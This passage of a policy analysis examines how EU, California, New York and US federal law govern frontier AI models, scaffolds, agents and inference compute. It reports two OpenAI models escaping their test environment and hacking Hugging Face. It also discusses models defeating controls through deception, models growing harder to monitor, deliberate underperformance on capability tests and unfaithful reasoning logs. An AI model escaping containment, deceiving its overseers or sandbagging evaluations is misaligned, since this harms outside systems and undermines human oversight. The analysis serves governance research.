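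The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties of model providers. They must document the model for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), give information to companies that build systems with the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers can skip some of the paperwork.

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", including open-weight ones. Their providers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. A model falls into this category if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must estimate the compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

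A provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark scores, but its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, so Anthropic could not have argued in Europe that Fable 5's classifiers took it out of the category while Mythos 5, with the same weights, stayed in. Once a model is in the category, safeguards count toward the provider's duty to reduce risk.

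The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A panel of scientists can prompt it to do so, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The FAQ explains this power but doesn't name any model the Commission has designated.

### Systems and their purposes

The Act divides systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier is high-risk systems. Some are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and systems that generate content. When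 the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would be subject to no duties.

A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Before selling it, the provider carries out or commissions a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements for its intended purpose. The organization that then uses the system is the deployer. A single hiring tool can involve four roles:

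| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A company that develops a general-purpose model | Documentation, plus testing and risk reduction for systemic-risk models |
| Model modifier | A company that fine-tunes the model | None as a model provider, unless the change is significant |
| System provider | A company that builds the hiring tool | High-risk requirements and conformity assessment |
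| Deployer | An employer that screens applicants with the tool | Following the instructions and overseeing the tool |

A company may have several of these roles. A developer that puts its own model into its own product is the provider of both and must follow both sets of rules.

### The law in December 2026

The rules for models are further along than those for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was less than a week before the first high-risk rules would have started to apply. Legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month, gives the current timetable:

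| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including fines |
| December 2, 2026 | New prohibitions that the Omnibus added |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus delayed the Annex III rules by 16 months and the product rules by a year.

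*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. By contrast, an employer that adds new tools to a hiring system in December 2026 does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

### Changing a model

A provider that retrains its own model usually doesn't create a new one in law, because the European Commission treats everything the provider does to the model from the start of the large pre-training run onward as part of one lifecycle. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle. Scaffolds can improve long after a model's release, so the provider cannot rely forever on a test it ran with older ones.

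Another company that changes the model becomes a provider only if it makes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes a provider if the compute it uses to modify the model is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

The Commission made the threshold relative so that large and small models would get equal treatment. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If a modifier retrains the whole network, the number of parameters stays the same, so the modifier crosses the threshold roughly when the new data amounts to more than a third of the old. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need more than 5 trillion tokens of new data.

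Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace it with one of the Act's general thresholds. The fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Two hypothetical models show the effect:

| Original model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Modifier's threshold if it knows this | Modifier's threshold if it does not |
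|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback is six times stricter in the first case and 60 times stricter in the second. A customer can therefore have duties only because the developer kept the figure secret.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks.

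The one-third rule can give odd results near the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model that took 9 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the company's addition is less than a third of the original compute, so the rule would not make it the provider. The Commission could still find the change significant, because the one-third figure is only an indicator.

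Small modifications are a bigger concern, because retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take far less than a third of the compute originally used to train it. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet the criterion, and the European Commission tells companies that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The Commission's best defense is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. That suggests the original provider should foresee smaller changes, including attempts to remove safeguards. This puts the duty on the company that knows the model best. But if that provider has published the weights, it may foresee the problem and be unable to do anything about copies that people have already downloaded.

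### Changing a high-risk system

A change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. This test doesn't depend on compute. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. Anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change becomes the system's provider.

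In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the Brussels research center CERRE, Schnurr (2026) applies the test to a hypothetical retailer that buys a system to rank outside job applicants. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a tool that analyzes video recordings of candidates. These changes are probably substantial if the original assessment did not anticipate them. The answer is less clear if the retailer only adjusts the scoring with settings the vendor supplied, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.

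A change is generally not substantial if the provider planned for it and assessed it in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. European suppliers of chromium trioxide had a similar incentive to describe uses broadly enough to cover all their customers. A broad description avoids repeated assessments, but the first assessment has to cover much more.

A second rule covers systems that were not originally high-risk. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot system to build a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if nobody has changed the chatbot. The chatbot's original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one.

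The rules work less well for combinations of systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's surgical risk, a second uses that estimate to suggest anesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the alarm for complications after surgery. The first vendor releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate. The update follows a plan in the original assessment, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive inputs that their vendors never tested. Patients could be at greater risk even though every vendor has followed the rules.

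Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as regulators have done for medical software. He also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates add up to a substantial change. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to his research series, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold. However, the periodic checks would add to their work, as he acknowledges.

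### What happens when someone adds a scaffold

A company uses no training compute when it connects a model to a command line, gives it a file for notes and lets it run for six hours. It also uses none when it raises the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, which AISI found could let models complete much longer hacking tasks. Both changes therefore count as zero FLOP under the one-third rule, and neither moves the model across the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

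Under Recital 111 of the Act, inference compute can count toward a model's total in one situation, when it is used to generate synthetic training data before the model's deployment. If a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, the compute used to produce those answers counts toward the new model's total. The total excludes compute that customers later use to get better answers.

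The European Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable measure for now because it combines the size of the model and the size of its data, and developers can estimate it easily. Developers can also calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. This is a good reason to use compute to decide when a company must contact the regulator, but a weaker reason to use it to judge how dangerous the finished model is.

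The European Commission can take a scaffold into account under other parts of the Act. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model as having systemic risk, and point (e) includes the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission says in an answer on AI agents that "the level of autonomy or tool use of the model can be decisive". The guidelines also advise providers that contest the systemic-risk label to describe the tools they expect the model to use and how much text it can handle.

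The Commission can designate a model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the guidelines say that this level will rise over time. Designation therefore works better for a small model that unexpectedly performs as well as the leaders than for one that trails them by a year but can break into company networks with a good scaffold. The companies face the same danger from either model. Annex XIII also allows the Commission to consider how many people use a model, but an attacker needs only one copy to cause harm.

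For models already in the systemic-risk category, the most useful provisions are in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that companies can sign and follow to show that they meet their duties. In its answer on agents, the Commission cites several passages on "the model's autonomous capabilities and its agentic use" from the code's safety chapter. Under one of these, in Appendix 3.2, evaluators should draw out the model's full abilities, for example by adjusting the scaffold, the tools and the inference compute. Their tests should match the way customers will probably use the model and the skills of people who might misuse it. Under the code, companies should also give evaluators enough computing power for long and repeated runs.

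These requests are consistent with AISI's later findings. The code does not set a minimum number of tokens, which is sensible because the right number depends on the task and will change. But two companies could both follow the code, use very different numbers of tokens and reach different conclusions about similar models.

The rules for systems add little to the regulation of hacking agents. The test for substantial modification applies only to high-risk systems. Schnurr's proposed list of changes that might meet this test includes "agent scaffolding", external tools and new instructions that unlock capabilities. If a system is not high-risk, however, "the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications" in principle, according to the Commission's general answers on the Act.

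Most coding agents are not high-risk under the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by what they do and which laws apply. In its table, a recruiting agent is high-risk, but an agent that writes, tests and deploys code is subject only to transparency duties under the Act, and may also fall under the EU's product cybersecurity law. Giving that coding agent better tools for finding vulnerabilities would make it more capable, but that alone would not make it high-risk. The Act mostly leaves the resulting danger to the model's provider, who may not know about the added tools.

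### Agents without a single purpose

The Act does not define an agent. The European Commission says that "AI agents are not a separate category of AI under the AI Act" and that the existing definitions of a system and a general-purpose model cover them. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it a system. Nannini and colleagues agree, and add that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, often with different providers.

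Their agreement doesn't settle which duties an agent has, because those depend largely on its intended purpose, and a general-purpose agent may not have one. Suppose a company gives all its employees an AI assistant, and someone in the personnel department asks it to summarize applications and then to compare the candidates' degrees. The company never decided to buy a hiring system, yet Schnurr thinks it could have become the provider of one. If such everyday use counts as a change of purpose under the law, thousands of employers could need conformity assessments for an office assistant. If it doesn't count, an employer could screen applicants with AI and avoid the rules by never calling the assistant a hiring tool.

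The problem is worse when the agent chooses its own steps. An employee might ask it to fill a vacancy by Friday, and the agent might search for applicants, rank them and reject most, although nobody deliberately deployed it to rank people. Schnurr argues that the rule on changes of purpose is not well suited to this case, because it assumes that a person or company has decided how to use the system. He asks the AI Office to say how responsibility should be divided between the agent's provider and the organization that runs it.

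Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing all of an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An agent that can send rejection letters to job applicants would then attract attention however its provider describes it. This is more practical than guessing at an agent's purpose, and it relies on observable features, as a good legal definition of a scaffold would. The list is harder to write for an agent with a web browser and a command line, because its possible actions have no obvious limit.

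Nannini and colleagues' strictest conclusion is that high-risk agents "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act" if their behavior changes in untraceable ways while they run, for example as they accumulate memories. The Act accepts changes that the provider anticipated and assessed, but if nobody can trace a change, the provider cannot show that the agent is still the system that passed the assessment. That reasoning holds for untraceable changes, but providers could often avoid the problem by keeping logs, limiting the agent's memory or restricting its tools.

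According to their paper, the AI Office had not published guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. The Commission called its views "only preliminary at this stage". In November, the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing agents as one of two possible subjects for future work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Checking what developers report

Because the system rules cover so few hacking agents, much depends on model providers testing their models properly and reporting the results honestly. On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their heavier duties. His firm represents providers in the EU, and he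 describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Such questions can reveal a danger that a compute threshold misses, but the Commission asked them after the incidents had happened.

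An open letter that month from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. As Uuk reports, the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. An inspector could compare a provider's compute estimate with its records of chips and training time. Test results are harder to verify, because a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators gave it poor tools and too few tokens. The AI Office would need to know the tools and token budget used for each score, and for the most worrying results it would have to repeat the test with better tools and more tokens.

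## American laws aimed at frontier developers

In the EU, a company has duties as a model provider because it trained or changed a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in July 2025 that American law instead base duties on the company, and regulate the few that develop the most advanced, or "frontier", AI. California and New York have since adopted laws that combine the two approaches. These laws apply to a developer that trains a large enough model, but many of the duties concern how it runs its business.

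### A threshold based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute alone. They argue that legislators can track a company's spending more easily than the design of its models, and that a high threshold spares start-ups.

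One objection to model thresholds is that "training compute" is hard to define. Legislators have to decide whether to count a failed run that restarts from a saved copy, or the compute used to produce synthetic training data. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a better architecture, then train a second powerful model with compute below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the second model should be covered because the first was. States might answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

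A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would avoid the arithmetic, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. That would be a serious loss, because much of what the public knows about the most advanced models comes from developers' own research.

Some of the risks also lie outside any single model. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems a company uses to monitor its AI. A company could run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

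Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of duties that a law could place on covered companies, but do not choose among them. The lightest would be to disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest could resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licenses and continuous inspections.

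Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure proposal would deal with scaffolds better than most of the rules described so far. A law that requires a report on each "new" model has to define how much change makes a model new. Under their proposal, a company would instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its models or systems. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make a system much more capable, whether by retraining the model or connecting it to other software.

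### Who would escape

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. They also think such maneuvers would be obvious in an industry with only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

They have more trouble with small firms. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule covering only the biggest spenders would miss many of the companies developing them. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to this. Strict limits on possessing and using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They would rather spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

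That situation may be close for hacking, since the leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Duties on frontier companies would still give defenders some warning, because what those companies find in their best models today is a fair guide to what anyone may be able to download next year. A rule on these companies could also require tests before a developer publishes weights, but most people who download and alter the model would be far too small to count as frontier developers.

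Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect frontier companies, or firms acting for them, to build and control the most widely used systems. That is plausible for chatbots with hundreds of millions of users, but it is less reassuring for hacking agents, because a single user can do harm with one. Brilliantov and colleagues got strong results from a model with just a command line and a few basic tools, so a handful of programmers could build a capable agent for far less than $1 billion.

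### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, that brought the act much closer to California's law. The amendment replaced the act's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

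The table uses the text of the California act, from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), and the amending bill, from the New York State Senate (2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same |
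| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Agency that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

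Whenever a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a short report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. It must review the framework every year and summarize its risk assessments whenever it deploys a model.

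Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

Neither law sets a standard for how safe a model must be. The company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. New York partly counters this by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Another bill in the New York State Senate would have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

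New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts. They must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Registration falls well short of licensing because the office does not judge whether the model is safe before accepting the statement.

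Ball and Ramakrishnan had considered a design like this, in which training one large model triggers duties that cover the company's wider activities. They called it a possible intermediate step with some of the drawbacks of a model threshold. A company that has never begun training a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under either law, however large its revenue. A start-up that crosses that threshold has the lighter duties, but the main penalty provisions mention only large frontier developers, so it appears to face no fine under them if it fails to report an incident.

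California's legislature anticipated some of these problems. It noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may someday pose catastrophic risks and require another law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, beginning by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would still decide whether to change the definitions.

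### Internal use and outside scaffolds

The California and New York laws both cover models that a large developer uses only inside the company. The developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must consider its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it.

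Neither law applies to an outside firm that only builds scaffolds. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and connecting a model to tools is not training. This is true even if the firm has billions of dollars in revenue and sells the most capable hacking agent on the market.

A firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model using little compute probably doesn't become a frontier developer. The model's total compute includes its original training as well as later changes, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used".

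The original developer has to consider the scaffolds that others build around its model, though the firms that build them have no such duty. Under both laws, deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software". Harm from such a combination is outside the definition of catastrophic risk only if the model did not materially contribute to it. A large developer should therefore consider what its model could do in someone else's hacking agent, although neither law specifies which tools or how many tokens to use in the tests.

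### Federal preemption

Congress could override both laws, and President Trump has pressed for a single national standard. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block one. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). That law mainly concerns the use of AI in important decisions, so the case does not directly test the laws on frontier developers.

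In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national standard (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). In July, AGORA's database of AI laws listed this framework as proposed but not enacted (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June that would temporarily preempt some state laws. The draft appears to be the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) attributes to Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

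No federal statute appears to have displaced either state's law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), checked on November 10, still gives January 1, 2027, as New York's start date. Both states can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, although New York would still want copies of the reports.

### Federal measures

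The federal government's measures for frontier developers are mostly voluntary. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

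This threshold depends on what a model can do, so it could cover a small model that a compute threshold would miss. But outsiders cannot check the tools or token budget used in a classified test. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, although ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require a license for two Anthropic models.

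The government kept the details of the voluntary framework private, which displeased smaller AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter asking Trump to release the framework.

Politico (2026) reported that two OpenAI models escaped their isolated research environment during testing in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require shutdown controls, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

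The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. A covered company must earn at least $500 million a year from that technology and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. The company would have to be able to stop the system and cut off users, and it would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to act, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could ask for reconsideration and then go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

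Unlike the state laws, the bill could cover a company that only builds scaffolds, because it includes anyone who "operates a system that incorporates such technology", though the revenue test would exclude all but the largest such companies. A company that only publishes weights for others to download would probably not be covered. The bill directs the department to consider milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a system's inference or reducing its compute.

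Lieu told CNBC (2026) in August that he wanted the bill passed by the end of the year. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and applies to its signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. These commitments are close to the middle range of duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan described. But the auditors have no deadline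 for finishing their work, and a promise to hire an auditor is much easier to keep than a promise to act on the findings.

### Rules for models under test

The Hugging Face incident happened before OpenAI had released the models, so a law that applies only from a product's release would have taken effect too late. SB 53 was already in force. If the models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, as OpenAI's most advanced models probably had, the company's framework and quarterly summaries should have covered the risks of using them internally. OpenAI did not yet have to publish a report on the models, because making them available only for testing does not count as deployment.

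It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident to California under SB 53. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, and a break-in at one company is unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, the incident could qualify only if the models used "deceptive techniques" to defeat OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Escaping from a test environment defeats a control but need not involve deception, and deception would not count if it occurred during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

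New York's law, which was not yet in force, defines an incident the same way, so its 72-hour deadline would bring faster reports of the same narrow group of events. A better definition for this purpose would include any case in which a model under test gains unauthorized access to an outside computer system, whatever the damage.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. A company covered because of its public products might also have to maintain shutdown controls for its unreleased models. But the government can intervene only in response to incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the event that prompted the bill. The government could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, so the test ended when the models got out. Amending the bill to say so would be simpler.

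General law applies whether or not a company has released a model. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, and a developer that loses control of a test may not have intended a break-in. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence instead, since developers already have a duty of reasonable care, but it would have to show that OpenAI had been careless.

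The accord comes closest to addressing what happened. Its promised controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording is not limited to released products, but the accord is voluntary and covers only six companies, which can withdraw.

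## Proposals to regulate inference compute and configurations

California and New York ask large developers how they test their models, but neither state specifies how many tokens those tests must use. Several researchers have recently proposed that the law cover how a model runs as well as how its developer trained it. In April 2026, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that researchers had not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. Governments have tried only parts of a few of these proposals.

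| Proposal | Measurement | Who measures | Who must act | Way around it | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at the full inference budget | Success at dangerous tasks | Developer or outside evaluator | Developer | Declare a low budget or use poor tools | Partly, under the EU code of practice |
| Logs of reasoning | The model's written reasoning | Company running the model | The same company | Reasoning that the model does not write down | Only companies' own logs |
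| Limit per task | Tokens spent on one task | Model provider | Model provider | Split the task | Only companies' own limits on speed |
| Limit per customer | Total tokens or chip capacity | Model or cloud provider | The same provider | Use several accounts or providers | US rule on remote computing |
| Customer checks | Identity and amount of compute | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Use a front company or private hardware | Ordinary account checks and the US rule |
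| Duties on downstream developers | New tools, budgets and purposes | Company making the change | The same company | Publish the scaffold for free | EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| Capability-based frontier | Test scores | Government testing body | Developer | Do badly on purpose | EU power to designate models |

### Tests at the budget customers can use

In *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of what training-compute thresholds miss. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, yet it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1.

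Under the proposal, a provider would declare the largest reasoning budget customers can set for one call to the model, and would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Auditors could compare the declaration with signed technical specifications and usage logs.

The phrase "one call" is the weak point because, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges, an agent may call a model hundreds of times during a task. A provider could truthfully declare a maximum of 100,000 tokens per call while a customer's scaffold made 500 calls and used 50 million tokens. The tests would also need a budget for the whole task.

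This proposal is the closest to current practice, because the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already calls for providers to take account of the computing resources available when a model runs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found reports of flexible token limits in hacking tests and of repeated attempts in tests on weapons of mass destruction. But the code does not tie the compute budget for tests to the compute budget customers get.

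Short tests of this kind cost very little compared with training a frontier model, though developers may still object to the expense of testing. AISI's short hacking exercises averaged about $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, so running all 71 ten times would cost roughly $7,100. Evaluators can also use the same runs to estimate results at lower token limits by recording how many tokens each successful attempt used. Tests that last for days or need expert graders cost much more, so a regulator could reserve them for models that do well on the cheaper ones.

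For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would accept a disclosure in the model card. The disclosure would describe how the developer tested the model, but it would not limit what users can do with the model.

### Logs of reasoning

Caparelli Piochi also wants companies to log a model's full reasoning in high-risk applications and show the log to auditors on request. If a model rejects a loan application, for example, the log might reveal that the model considered where the applicant lived.

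A model's written reasoning does not always match the computation that produced its answer, so a log that shows no problems would be weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The proposal would therefore require providers to disclose any reasoning that does not appear as text, as well as training methods that reward particular reasoning steps, which may make the text less faithful. Auditors could use these disclosures to judge when to distrust a log, but researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that a log is faithful.

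Ansari's second paper, *Beyond Training*, shows how much current practice varies. According to documentation from May 2026, Anthropic offered customers either raw reasoning or a summary, and OpenAI offered only summaries. Google showed full reasoning in its own console but gave outside programs only a cryptographic signature. For some powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, Google's cloud service kept prompts and responses for 60 days. A logging law would have to specify which of these records count as logs.

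The law would also have to define high-risk applications. If legislators borrowed the EU's list, the law would cover hiring tools but miss most hacking agents.

### Measures that providers could adopt now

*Beyond Training* rates twenty measures for governing AI models while they run. It gives fifteen of them its top rating, "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. These fifteen include counting tokens, identifying account holders, limiting how fast customers can use a model, filtering its answers, isolating its tools from other systems, and cutting off access. Providers developed many of these measures for billing, security or abuse prevention, so a regulator could require them fairly soon.

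Most of the other five would prove that a provider's records are accurate. A secure area of a chip could certify which model produced an answer, and Ansari expects that technology to be ready in two to three years. A mathematical proof could do the same without revealing the weights, but producing one for a large model is still far too slow and expensive.

A top rating is therefore weak evidence that a measure would stop someone determined to evade it. Ansari judges thirteen of the twenty measures adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs the model on its own servers. These are one researcher's judgments, although a second rater gave the same readiness rating to five of the seven measures in a random sample.

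A law could require test reports immediately, because cloud companies already produce them. But none of the companies signs its results in a way that lets outsiders verify them, and a dishonest developer could test one version of a model and deploy another.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If the fine-tuned model still runs on a provider's servers, however, the provider can keep its separate filters and usage limits in place.

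### Limits per task and limits per customer

A limit on tokens per task restricts how long a model can work on one problem, while a limit on total compute per customer restricts how much work the customer can do altogether. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, similarly distinguishes between a single request, which uses far less compute than training, and all the requests to a popular model, which can together use several orders of magnitude more. A 50-million-token task on a model that needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token takes 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's training threshold.

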